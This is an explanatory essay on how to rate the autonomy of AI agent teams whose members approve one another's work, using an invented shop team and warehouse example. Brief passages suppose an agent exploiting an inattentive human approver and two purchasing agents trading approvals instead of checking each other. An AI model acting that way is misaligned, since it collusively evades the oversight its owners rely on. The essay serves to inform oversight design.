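# Rating the autonomy of AI agent collectives whose members oversee one another

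## How autonomy levels work and what changes when agents oversee one another

An autonomy level is a grade for how far a system's developers designed it to operate without an overseer's involvement. Engineers first used such grades for remote-controlled machinery and later for cars. They now apply them to AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can take actions such as searching the web, editing files, running code or placing an order. At a low level, a person usually approves most of what the agent does. At a high level, the person hands over a task and comes back for the result.

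Most of these scales describe one machine and one human. But many agents now work in teams, and in some teams other agents approve and correct the work, a role the scales assign to a person. There is no standard method for rating such teams.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace disagreement over the word "agent" back to the 1970s and find that leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic reserves the term for systems in which a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. This definition is broad enough to avoid most of the disagreement,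 and its breadth matters again when several agents work together.

Groups of agents are usually called "agentic AI". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the phrase for several coordinated agents that break a task down, collaborate over long periods and need minimal human supervision. A *collective* is a set of AI agents, sometimes with human members, that works on shared tasks and is rated as one system. A collective that includes humans is a *mixed team*. Each agent or person in a collective is a *member*, and the *boundary* separates the rated system from everything outside it. *Internal oversight* occurs when one member reviews, approves or corrects another. *External oversight* comes from someone outside the boundary, who may also be able to shut the system down.

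### The older scales

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of people steering underwater vehicles from a distance, set out ten levels of automation that became the model for most later scales. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that later researchers stretched it to all the activity of complex teams of humans and machines. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. The standards body SAE International published a separate scale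 for road vehicles in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The level depends on the role the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

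### The five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang

Several scales rate the autonomy of AI agents, and Lassiter and Bent compare four of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels used for automated driving and grade a system by how much of the work it can do alone. Morris and colleagues grade by the role the AI plays, from tool to independent agent. The OECD's scale has four levels, from a human making every decision to a human entirely out of the loop. Feng and colleagues grade by the role left to the user, meaning whoever, human or AI, made the initial request. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without that user's involvement.

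*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts their scale unchanged and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. From here on, L1 to L5 refer to this scale. Each level has a role for the user and a minimum set of controls that the developers must provide.

| Level | The user's role | Controls the level requires |
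|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user manages the planning; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Control can pass from agent to user and back; both can see a shared picture of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Interfaces that draw out detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks for approval of consequential actions; the user can set the conditions under which it asks |
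| L5 | Observer | An emergency off switch |

To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at each of the five levels, with the same model, tools and request. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer screen. The user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user plans the research and does much of it. The agent stays in the background. It proposes search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. It may suggest an action unprompted but cannot carry it out until the user agrees, and it does not make judgement calls such as which data source to trust. Microsoft Copilot is one of the paper's examples.

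At L2, the user and agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, for example to keep the data analysis and leave the agent to read and summarise reports. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides whether to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over its work immediately. OpenAI's Operator product is an L2 agent, despite its name.

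The agent takes the lead at L3. It plans and carries out most of the task over long stretches and consults the user for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature deserves a closer look or whether the references seem reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment and ask for changes, but cannot freely rewrite its output and may have no way to take over directly.

An L4 agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. For example, it may need a password, a signature, or help with a failure it cannot get past. When deciding on the report's format, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent picks bullet points and asks for confirmation. Feng and colleagues see two weaknesses in this arrangement. A user who receives only approval requests may stop reading them, and an agent with aims contrary to the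 user's could exploit that inattention. The agent may also misjudge which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

At L5 the user can only read the activity logs and press the off switch. When the agent meets an obstacle, it tries again or changes its approach until it has a finished report. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when nobody steps in. They see a case for L5 in sealed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for material so complex that a human would introduce errors.

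### Autonomy as a design choice

The same agent can appear at any of the five levels because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent is able to do. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent left alone with a simple, well-defined job has high autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the tools an agent can use. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

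According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability and expect higher levels of autonomy to come with advances in capability. The positions can be reconciled because capability limits how much a developer can sensibly leave to an agent, and the developer then chooses how much to leave within that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance scheme written for a large enterprise, works roughly this way. Its assessors grade an agent's capability on five levels, and the grade informs but does not determine the level of autonomy they allow.

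In a working product, operators set an agent's autonomy level in the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools and manages its turns. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common arrangements. The harness can stop the agent before each consequential action and wait for approval. It can let the agent act and show a person the result before the work continues. Or it can let the agent work until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then call for a human. Operators can choose a different arrangement for each task and each tool. A rater therefore learns a good deal about the level from an agent's approval rules and little from its benchmark scores. Editing those rules can change the level even when the model stays the same.

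*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documentation to apply the scale to 30 widely used products, treating each as one agent. Most products received a range of levels. Chat assistants generally sit between L1 and L3, yet within one product ordinary chat may be L1 while a "deep research" mode reaches L3 to L5. Browser agents were rated L4 to L5. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, gives its user little chance to step in once a task is under way.

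Platforms on which businesses build their own agents are the most instructive group, because their rating depends on which stage is rated. People are closely involved in setting up the triggers and permissions, and AI help at that stage rates L1 to L2. The finished agents start by themselves when an email arrives or a record changes, and Staufer and colleagues rate them L3 to L5. L3 is hard to reconcile with their remark that no human takes part while the task runs, because an L3 agent consults its user. Even for a single agent, a rater has to choose between the brief setup and the much longer period of operation, and this problem is worse for a collective.

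### A team that checks its own work

For example, a team of five agents might maintain the software of an online shop: a planner, two coders, a reviewer and a release agent. Every Monday, a human owner writes down the goals, such as speeding up the checkout page and fixing the refund system. The planner breaks the goals into tasks for the coders. The coders submit each change to the reviewer, which approves or refuses it. The release agent puts approved changes into the live shop. If the agents cannot settle a matter among themselves, they pass the decision to the owner, which is called an *escalation*.

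A *reviewer* is any member or outsider that checks another's proposed action or finished work. In this team, one agent only reviews. Its review is *binding* because a refusal stops the change, which makes it a stronger check than advice a coder could ignore.

Real systems already contain agents that judge other agents' work, though they may lack the power to enforce their judgments. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) is a system for developing economic theory in which "gate" agents read what the working agents have written. A gate agent issues a verdict and a severity rating, and recommends which earlier stage the work should return to. It cannot enforce any of this, and a human confirms the return, so a person is involved when an agent finds fault with the work. In the invented team, the reviewer sends a faulty change back on its own, and the owner is never told.

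Suppose that in an ordinary week the coders submit 200 changes. All 200 go to the reviewer and two end up with the owner.

A coder's user is the planner, because the planner made the request. The planner also does the high-level planning, and the coder starts work only when the planner calls on it. These controls match L1 in the table. Another agent must also approve every change the coder makes before it goes any further. Someone who inspected this coder alone would find it very closely supervised.

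The team as a whole looks quite different, because it plans, writes, checks and releases software from one Monday to the next while the owner decides two cases out of 200. The *human involvement rate*, the share of actions or decisions that a human approves, changes or stops, is 1 percent of submitted changes. The denominator always needs stating, because the same two decisions would be a far smaller share of all file edits and test runs. The Monday goals hardly affect the rating, since a user at any level has to make a request. To the owner, this is an L4 system that seldom requests input. It falls short of L5 only because the owner can still answer an escalation, which an L5 observer cannot do.

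Both descriptions are accurate, but they put the same software at opposite ends of the scale. Common definitions of autonomy do not resolve this, because they assume that the approver is human. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention, and a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. The coder pauses at every checkpoint, but a human almost never intervenes, so it has high autonomy by the first definition and low autonomy by the second. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels for regulated settings and describes them as a division of control, review and responsibility "between the human and the agent". That description has no obvious place for an agent supervised by another agent.

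Johnson and colleagues split autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, which is operating without outside help, and *self-directedness*, which is freedom from outside control. This distinction explains part of the clash. A machine that performs every part of a task but moves only on a human's initiative is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. The coder is much like that machine, except that software directs it. It can write the whole change unaided but can decide almost nothing about what happens to the change. The team is also self-sufficient, and from one Monday to the next it is almost entirely self-directed.

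The gap can widen without anyone intending it. If the owner adds a second reviewer, so that each change needs two approvals, every coder looks more tightly controlled. But the owner sees no more of the work, and may well see less, since the second reviewer could settle some of the disputes that used to reach a human. A rater who assessed each member separately would record a fall in autonomy even if the owner was deciding fewer cases. The second reviewer may make the shop safer by catching faults that the first one misses. That would improve the checking, but an autonomy level is supposed to record how far the system runs without its human overseer.

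Feng and colleagues touch on this problem when they discuss how to combine agents. They argue that a system of only L1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for an operator to assign work. The invented shop team avoids this because its planner assigns the tasks. A system of only L5 agents, they argue, might have so little communication between its parts that people would find it hard to steer, debug or audit. Feng and colleagues expect better results from a mixture of levels or from many L2 agents working together. These remarks are about whether the parts will cooperate, and they don't give a level for any of these systems as a whole. Their definition of an agent would allow such a rating, since a compound system may contain several AI models, and the shop team could count as a single large agent. But a rater who treats the team this way still has to decide whether to ignore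 the 200 approvals inside it as internal workings or count them as supervision, which would lower the rating.

A rater can start by deciding whose oversight lowers the rating and where the system's boundary lies. The next step is to map who can approve, correct or stop each kind of decision, and to measure how much humans are involved. The rater then tests the reviewers' *catch rate*, the share of harmful or faulty proposals that they stop. If the team has human members, the rater works out where they belong. Finally, the rater turns the findings into a rating and reports it with the choices behind it.

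## Decide whose oversight lowers the rating

In an ordinary week, the shop team's reviewer decides on 200 changes and its human owner decides on two. Before giving the team a level, a rater must decide which of these decisions count as oversight, and could use one of three rules. Under the *any-agent rule*, a check by any person or program lowers the rating. Under the *human-only rule*, only checks by people lower it. Under the *outsider rule*, only checks from outside the boundary lower it, whether a person or a program makes them.

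| Rule | Checks that count in a week | Result for the shop team |
|---|---|---|
| Any-agent | The reviewer's 200 and the owner's 2 | Closely supervised, since every change needs an approval |
| Human-only | The owner's 2 | L4 |
| Outsider | The owner's 2 | L4 |

The human-only and outsider rules give the same result here because the only human involved is also the only outsider. They give different results once a person joins the team or another company's software inspects it.

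### Oversight by any other agent

*Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) makes the fullest case for the any-agent rule. It starts from the definition most researchers used at the time, freedom from human intervention, oversight or control. That definition suits one agent working for one person, but in a large system where groups of agents form around particular goals, the human may be far removed from what a given agent does. Barber and Martin therefore widen the definition to freedom from control by any other agent, humans included. They also require that the agent actively use its capabilities to pursue its goals, which excludes a program that nobody interferes with because it does nothing.

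Taken literally, no agent could meet this standard, since every agent works among others that affect it somehow. So Barber and Martin separate three kinds of intervention:

- *Changing the environment.* One coder renames a file that the other coder also uses.
- *Influencing beliefs.* The reviewer mentions that the checkout page loads slowly on old phones.
- *Determining goals or tasks.* The planner assigns a coder the fault in the refund system.

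Many messages do more than one of these. The planner's assignment also changes what the coder believes, because the coder now knows what the planner wants, and the message's arrival slightly changes the environment. Barber and Martin classify each interaction by its main effect. They accept that this is difficult when nobody knows how an agent works inside, and leave better methods to future work. It is still difficult with language models, because a coder may treat a mild suggestion from the reviewer as an order.

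Barber and Martin hold that only control over goals and tasks affects autonomy. An agent that learns a new fact or finds its surroundings changed still decides how to respond, but an agent under another's authority does not, because its superior can assign it a goal without persuading it. They then drop the words "oversight" and "control" from their definition because they think any effective oversight must work by changing what the agent sets out to do.

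This gives a principled reason to treat binding review differently from advice. When the reviewer refuses a change, the coder loses one task (getting the change released) and gains another (repairing it), so the refusal reduces the coder's autonomy. A comment that the coder may ignore only influences its beliefs. The distinction is less clear when the reviewer sends the coder no message and the release system rejects anything without an approval. The main effect then looks like a change in the environment. A rater should probably still count it as reducing the coder's autonomy, since the coder can no longer pursue the goal of releasing that change, but the categories leave room for argument.

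Barber and Martin also grade autonomy separately for each goal. Their example is a thermostat, which some people call autonomous and others don't. Both sides can agree that it keeps a room within a temperature range by itself and that it does not choose the temperature, so they disagree only about which goal matters more. In Barber and Martin's final definition, an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal is the degree to which other agents stay out of its decisions about how to pursue that goal.

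A coder in the shop team has a good deal of autonomy over how to write code, very little over whether it reaches customers, and none over which fault to work on. The team as a whole is more like the thermostat, because the owner sets the target on Monday and the team works out how to meet it.

The any-agent rule is hard to apply to a team because Barber and Martin's definition concerns interference by *another* agent. If the team is being rated, the reviewer is part of it, and its 200 decisions are no more outside interference than a person's second thoughts are. To reach the low rating in the table, a rater has to rate each member separately and then apply the result to the team, and the definition does not support that second step.

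Member ratings can also go out of date quickly. Barber and Martin describe agents that reorganise while they work, changing who makes the decisions for a goal and who must carry them out. If the planner took over reviewing, the coders' earlier ratings would no longer be accurate.

### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is relational. An agent is autonomous *from* something, such as the stimuli in its environment or other agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that the relation concerns a particular goal and resource. On this view, "How autonomous is this coder?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't specify what or whom the coder is autonomous from, or for which goal and resource.

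With the missing parts filled in, the two clashing descriptions of the shop team stop clashing:

| Who | From whom | About what | How much autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coder | The planner | Which task to take on | None |
| A coder | The reviewer | Releasing a change | None |
| A coder | The owner | Releasing a change | Almost complete |
| The team | The owner | The week's goals | None |
| The team | The owner | Releasing a change | Almost complete |

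A member can have little autonomy from its peers while the group has a lot of autonomy from humans.

The two kinds of oversight may even support each other. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that acting within a group can limit an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. A coder working alone on the live shop would probably have to bring every change to the owner. In the team, it brings them to the reviewer instead, and the owner, who trusts this arrangement, leaves the coder alone. The coder has more freedom from people because it accepted less freedom from other agents.

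In an earlier paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a client that delegates a task to a contractor. The client can check whether the contractor succeeded, assign that check to the contractor or a third agent, or leave the work unchecked. They say the contractor becomes more autonomous of the client when the client specifies the task less fully, leaves the contractor more decisions, or either drops the check or assigns it to the contractor.

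That list does not include handing the checking to a third agent, which matters for the shop. If the contractor is the whole team, the reviewer is a member of it, so the owner has handed the checking to the contractor and the team's autonomy from the owner goes up. If the contractor is a single coder, the reviewer is a third agent, and nothing on the list suggests that the coder has gained autonomy. The reviewer does the same work in both cases, and only the unit being rated differs.

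None of this requires the team to have aims of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish agents that may only execute a given plan, agents that may choose their own plan for a given goal, and agents that may choose their own goals. The shop team is the second kind, because it gets its goals from the owner every Monday and chooses its own plans. It falls well short of the full social autonomy that Castelfranchi described in 1995 and that Omicini lists condition by condition in *On Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides from 2013. A fully autonomous agent has goals that don't derive from anyone else's will, and it takes on other agents' goals only when doing so serves its own.

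Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, tried to organise the many definitions of autonomy. They used the Vowels approach, which describes a multi-agent system by its agents, environment, interactions, organisation and users. From an external perspective, an agent can have autonomy from its user, other agents, the norms of its organisation, its environment and itself. They separate this from an internal perspective, which concerns how the agent reaches its decisions.

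The separate entries for users, other agents and norms are useful to a rater. If the owner counts as the user, a coder in the shop has high user autonomy and low social autonomy. It also has low norm autonomy, because the team has a standing rule that no change goes out unreviewed. That rule would bind the coder even in a week when the reviewer approved everything, so a rater who counted only the reviewer's refusals would miss it.

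Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, study groups of agents that look like a single agent from outside, and they too reject a single scale of autonomy. An agent that commits to waiting for another's permission loses what they call *deontic autonomy*, even if it has every skill and resource the task needs. An observer can detect the loss in the messages agents exchange while they work, since some of those messages permit, forbid or require an action.

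They also ask how a member's autonomy constrains its group's. For most kinds of autonomy, including deontic autonomy, members may not have more than the group does, since otherwise a member could make commitments that the group was not free to honour. The constraint runs in one direction only. If the shop team had to wait for the owner's permission before each release, every coder would have to wait too. But a rater can't infer from a coder's need for permission that the team needs it too, so approvals inside the team are not grounds for giving the whole team a low level.

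### When the user is another agent

The L1 to L5 scale counts only the involvement of the *user*, who may be a person or an AI, so it doesn't follow any of the three rules exactly. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes a request to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent may ask questions in return, but this doesn't make it a user, because it didn't start the exchange.

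In the shop, the planner is the coder's user, so the planner's involvement counts. The reviewer requests nothing from the coder. The coder requests a review when it submits a change, which makes it the reviewer's user. The reviewer's refusal is therefore a response to a request, like the medical agent's questions, and does not affect the coder's level.

This makes an agent's rating depend on whether its user or another member of the collective approves its work, which should not matter much. Suppose the planner gives a coder an entire task, lets it plan the work, and steps in only to approve the finished change. The planner is the coder's user and is acting as an approver, so the coder is at L4. Now suppose the planner passes the approvals to the reviewer, along with the same checklist and the same power to refuse. If the planner can now intervene only with an off switch, the coder moves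 to L5, even though it can't do anything it couldn't do before.

Among Falcone and Castelfranchi's four options for a client, giving the checking to a third agent is very different from letting it drop. The L1 to L5 scale doesn't distinguish the two, because in both cases the user has stopped checking.

It seems better to keep the definition of the user as it stands and record reviewers separately than to treat a reviewer as the deputy of whoever appointed it. The coder would stay at L4 if the reviewer counted as the planner's deputy, and so as the planner. But the owner set up the shop team and, through it, the reviewer, so the reviewer could also count as the owner's deputy. The owner would then be "involved" in all 200 changes, including the 198 that the owner never hears about.

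The definition gives a sensible rating for the team as a whole as long as a person is in charge. The owner makes the request, and the owner's two decisions determine the level. But the definition doesn't require the user to be a person. If a business-planning agent wrote the Monday goals and settled the two disputes, the team would still be L4, with an AI as its approver. An L4 rating therefore needs a note on whether the user is human.

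### Only human oversight

Raters who adopt the human-only rule avoid that problem by definition. The rule also fits how many engineers already use the word "autonomy". Omicini's slides reproduce a four-level scale from an American military plan for unmanned vehicles that assigns levels by how much and how often humans need to intervene. At the top level, "fully autonomous", a system turns goals from humans into tasks and performs them without human interaction, though a human can still step in during an emergency or change the goals. The shop team comes close to that description, and its internal reviews would not affect its rating.

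Battaglia (2026) points out in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that until recently nobody had to ask why a human's approval should count for more than a program's, because humans exercised all control over machines. Now that people and artificial agents work side by side, we need to specify which kind of agent is exercising control. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over weapons that select their own targets and has since spread to self-driving cars and surgical robots.

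Battaglia draws on work by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who identify three functions of human control over weapons. A human should be able to step in when the machine malfunctions, someone should be answerable when things go wrong, and decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property should stay with people. The stakes are lower for a software team, but the same functions help show which parts of human oversight an AI reviewer could replace. It could catch malfunctions, perhaps better than a tired person would, but it can't keep decisions in human hands. In Battaglia's view it also could not be answerable, because answering for an action means recognising other people's demands for reasons and responding to them as one member of a moral community to another.

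Under this rule, the rating doesn't reflect good internal review. If the owner removed the reviewer and let the coders release whatever they liked, the owner would still decide roughly two cases a week and the team would still be L4, although customers would notice the difference. The rule is still worth keeping because an autonomy level is not a safety score, but this limitation is a reason to publish the level with some account of the internal checks.

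A human check can also be ineffective. Battaglia reports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's argument that a person may be present in a process and able to influence parts of it, yet have no effect on the parts that matter most. For example, an owner who could veto a new button colour but not a change to the payment code would add to the count of human decisions but have little control over the shop.

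### Two test cases

So far, the human-only and outsider rules have given the same results. Two more cases distinguish all three rules and show which factors affect each rule's result.

In a hypothetical warehouse, two agents do the purchasing at night. Each can draft orders, but neither can place one until the other approves it. No human is on call, and the only human control is an off switch.

Under the any-agent rule, both agents count as closely supervised, and so does the pair if the rater applies the individual results to it. Anyone who read that rating would assume that someone was monitoring the warehouse's money. Under the human-only rule, the pair is L5. The outsider rule also gives L5, provided the rater puts both agents inside one boundary. If the rater assesses each agent separately, each counts as the other's outsider and both look supervised again, so the rule is reliable only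 if the boundary is drawn correctly.

On the relational view, each agent has no autonomy from its partner in placing orders, while the pair has complete autonomy from humans. Both claims are correct, and a warehouse owner would need to know them.

How much mutual approval restrains the two agents depends on their goals. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes *mutual dependence*, in which two agents need each other for a shared goal, from *reciprocal dependence*, in which each needs the other for a separate goal of its own. If both agents are trying to keep the warehouse stocked within one budget, each has a reason to refuse the other's bad orders. But if one buys for the furniture department and the other for the garden department, neither has a stake in the other's success, and the easiest course for both is to trade approvals.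 The any-agent rule gives the same low rating in both cases.

Each agent might also wait for the other to go first, in which case no orders would go out. The pair would be useless but would remain at L5, because the level depends on who intervenes, and nobody does.

In the second case, the shop's reviewer is at first a person on the team's staff who reads all 200 changes and can refuse any of them. The owner then replaces this person with an AI reviewer that has the same powers.

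Under the any-agent rule, the swap doesn't change the rating, because the coders face the same checks and are as free as before. The rating also stays the same under the outsider rule, because the reviewer is inside the boundary both before and after the swap. (If the reviewer had been outside, an AI outsider would have replaced a human one, and the rating still wouldn't change.) The rating on the L1 to L5 scale doesn't change either, since neither reviewer made the request. The rating rises only under the human-only rule, because the human involvement rate drops from every submitted change to two in 200.

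Supporters of the rules disagree mainly about whether the rating *should* rise. It is hard to see why it should if we consider only the coders, who can do exactly what they could before. The new reviewer may be stricter than the old one, in which case a reader who takes a higher autonomy level to mean higher risk would be misled. But the difference is large for customers, because a person used to see each change before it reached them and could be asked about it afterwards, and now no person does.

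The accountability part of this argument depends on Battaglia's claim that machines can't be answerable. But the philosopher List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents. If such systems existed, the swap would matter less. The human-only rule would still be better in this case, because people mostly consult an autonomy level to find out how far humans are still involved, and a rating that stayed the same when the last person left the process would mislead them.

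### Does the team govern itself?

The outsider rule has a different attraction in that it matches the original use of the word "autonomy". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greek *autonomos* described city states that governed themselves, and people began to think of autonomy mainly as a property of persons only in the Enlightenment. A city with courts, magistrates and an assembly has many internal checks, and its citizens need permission for many things. We wouldn't call the city less autonomous because of these checks, since they are how it governs itself. It loses autonomy when a foreign power can overrule it.

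By the same reasoning, the reviewer's refusals are part of how the shop team governs itself, and a rater who counts them against the team's autonomy has misunderstood them. But the comparison works only if the team is the kind of thing that can govern itself, which is a question that theories of group agency address.

List, who developed the theory with Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011), sets three conditions for being an intentional agent. The entity must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the world in line with both. Organised groups such as firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. List argues that we have provisional grounds to treat their agency as real because we can't explain their behaviour well without it. For example, economists' best explanations rely on modelling firms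 as agents that maximise profit, just as physicists' best explanations rely on gravity.

The shop team looks like a reasonable candidate for a group agent. It has a record of known faults and test results, has goals for the week, and releases software. An owner who says refunds are urgent can predict that the team will deal with refunds before the checkout page, without knowing which coder will do the work. Quarrels between the coders and the reviewer don't count against this, because List allows for deep and lasting disagreement inside a group agent, as long as treating the group as an agent still explains what it does overall.

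List also insists that coordination alone isn't enough. Workers on strike and villagers who build something together are acting jointly, but the agents are still the individuals. A sceptic could say the same about the shop, where the planner holds the goals and decides the order of work, and the others do as they are told. Perhaps the planner's behaviour explains everything and the "team" is shorthand. The two purchasing agents are an even weaker candidate for a group agent, particularly if they only trade approvals. The underlying philosophy is also unsettled. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

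It would be inconvenient if raters had to wait for this dispute to end, and they don't. A group need not be an agent for someone to measure how it behaves and how often outsiders step in. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered* (2021), do the first of these for groups of robots. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program could produce within a time limit and work out what share of them reach the goal. They call this share *fulfilment* and read it as a measure of how little the robot needs to rely on others:

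fulfilment = (courses of events that reach the goal) ÷ (all courses of events the program can produce)

The same ratio works for a group. Goodrich and colleagues ran 1,800 simulations of swarms of 50, 100 and 200 simple robots searching for a target area, and approximated fulfilment by the share of robots that arrived. In open space, larger swarms did better because more robots were searching and news of a find spread further. With many obstacles, larger swarms did worse. About 20 percent of the robots arrived in swarms of 50 but only a few percent in swarms of 200, because the obstacles split the swarm into groups that could no longer pass on the news. Goodrich and colleagues got these results without first establishing that a swarm has beliefs or goals of its own.

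Their measure can't replace the L1 to L5 scale because it ranks robots by capability. A robot that succeeds more often with human help moves up a level on their measure, whereas heavy reliance on a human would lower its rating on the scale used here. A rater can still adopt their practice of setting a boundary around a group and measuring the group. A rater can count the owner's two decisions whether or not the team is an agent in List's sense.

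The self-government argument therefore works only if the group is an agent. In that case, it explains why internal checks don't reduce the group's autonomy. Otherwise, a high rating under the outsider rule means only that the group runs without outsiders, not that it directs itself. The argument also implies that a human member's veto is part of the team's self-government, just as a citizen's vote is part of a city's. Some of its supporters may not want this result, because if an owner joined the team and kept approving every change, the outsider rule would no longer count those approvals as oversight.

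### Choosing a rule

Because autonomy is relational, a rater can choose whose oversight lowers the rating based on who will read it and what they need to decide, rather than looking for one correct rule.

The any-agent rule is most useful to engineers who build or maintain a collective, when they apply it to one member at a time. It shows them which checks a coding agent works under, and so which checks it would lose if they moved it to a team without a reviewer. It is a poor rule for rating the whole collective, because a developer could lower the rating just by adding more AI reviewers.

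The outsider rule suits a buyer, insurer or auditor who wants to know whether anyone independent of the team can stop it. A reviewer within the team, whether a person or a program, may share its deadlines and blind spots. An inspection agent run by another company may be more independent. The rule needs a defensible boundary between members and outsiders, though, because a developer who can draw it freely can count internal checks as external ones.

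For a general-purpose level, the human-only rule is the best default. Most readers want to know how much people are still involved, which is also the concern behind laws that require a human overseer. It is also the only one of the three rules under which replacing a human reviewer with an AI always counts as less human oversight. The rater should still specify whose oversight the level refers to and which action it covers, because "L4" alone includes neither. From "L4 with respect to its human owner, for releasing changes to the live shop", the reader can see who can step in and over what. That rating doesn't cover the 200 reviews inside the team.

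## Draw the boundary of the system being rated

Suppose the shop's owner stops running the reviewer and buys reviews from another company instead. The new reviewer uses the same model and checklist, reads the same 200 changes a week and refuses the same ones. The switch would not affect the coders' work, but the outsider rule would give the team a very different rating.

| Rule | Reviewer is a member | Reviewer is another company's service |
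|---|---|---|
| Any-agent | Closely supervised | Closely supervised |
| Human-only | L4 | L4 |
| Outsider | L4, since only the owner's 2 decisions count | Closely supervised, since every change needs an outsider's approval |

The same approvals count as external oversight if the reviewer is outside the boundary. This matters because the owner of an in-house reviewer can loosen its checklist the first time it delays an important release, while an independent company can keep refusing approval.

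Even under the human-only rule, a rater who draws the boundary too narrowly can miss human decisions. Suppose the reviewing company's staff personally decide 30 doubtful changes a week, none of them among the owner's two. A rater who looks only inside the shop finds two human decisions, while one who follows the changes to the reviewing company finds 32, or 16 percent of the 200. Including the reviewer also adds its test runs to any count of the team's actions, which increases the denominator.

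### Tests for membership

Four questions help decide whether a component is a member. The table applies them to three possible reviewers: one the shop runs itself, one it hires from a company that lets the owner write the checklist, and one a payment-card network imposes on every shop that accepts its cards.

| Question | In-house reviewer | Hired service | Card network's inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
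| Who can replace or reconfigure it? | The shop's owner | The shop's owner | The card network |
| Whose goals does it serve? | The shop's | The shop's, for a fee | The card network's |
| Who operates it? | The shop | Another company | The card network |
| Could the work finish without it? | No, under the shop's rules | No, under the shop's rules | No, under the network's rules |

The in-house reviewer is clearly a member. The inspector is an outsider on every question except the last. The hired service is harder to classify, because another company operates it but the shop's owner decides what it checks and can cancel the contract. It should probably count as a member, since the owner can weaken it as easily as an in-house reviewer.

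Computer security has a similar practice. An official authorises a US government system before it goes into use, and someone has to decide which components the authorisation covers. The glossary entry *system boundary*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes all the components authorised together and excludes connected systems that are authorised separately. Rise8's *Policy* quotes NIST's fuller guidance, which gives organisations flexibility in drawing the boundary but notes that the elements inside it are generally under the same direct management.

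Who operates a component is, by itself, weak evidence of whether it belongs to the system. Many agents run on a model that another company hosts, and a coding agent that does so is still part of its team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats an organisation and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent in such cases.

Goals are better evidence but harder to observe. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should group AI agents by shared goals so that it can penalise the right one. The paper imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law must treat them as one.

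By the same reasoning, a reviewer that gains whenever the coders gain hardly counts as an outsider, whatever the contract says. Arbel and colleagues also warn that two AIs can behave alike while pursuing different goals. A rater will therefore usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who pays the reviewer and who bears the loss when a bad change gets through.

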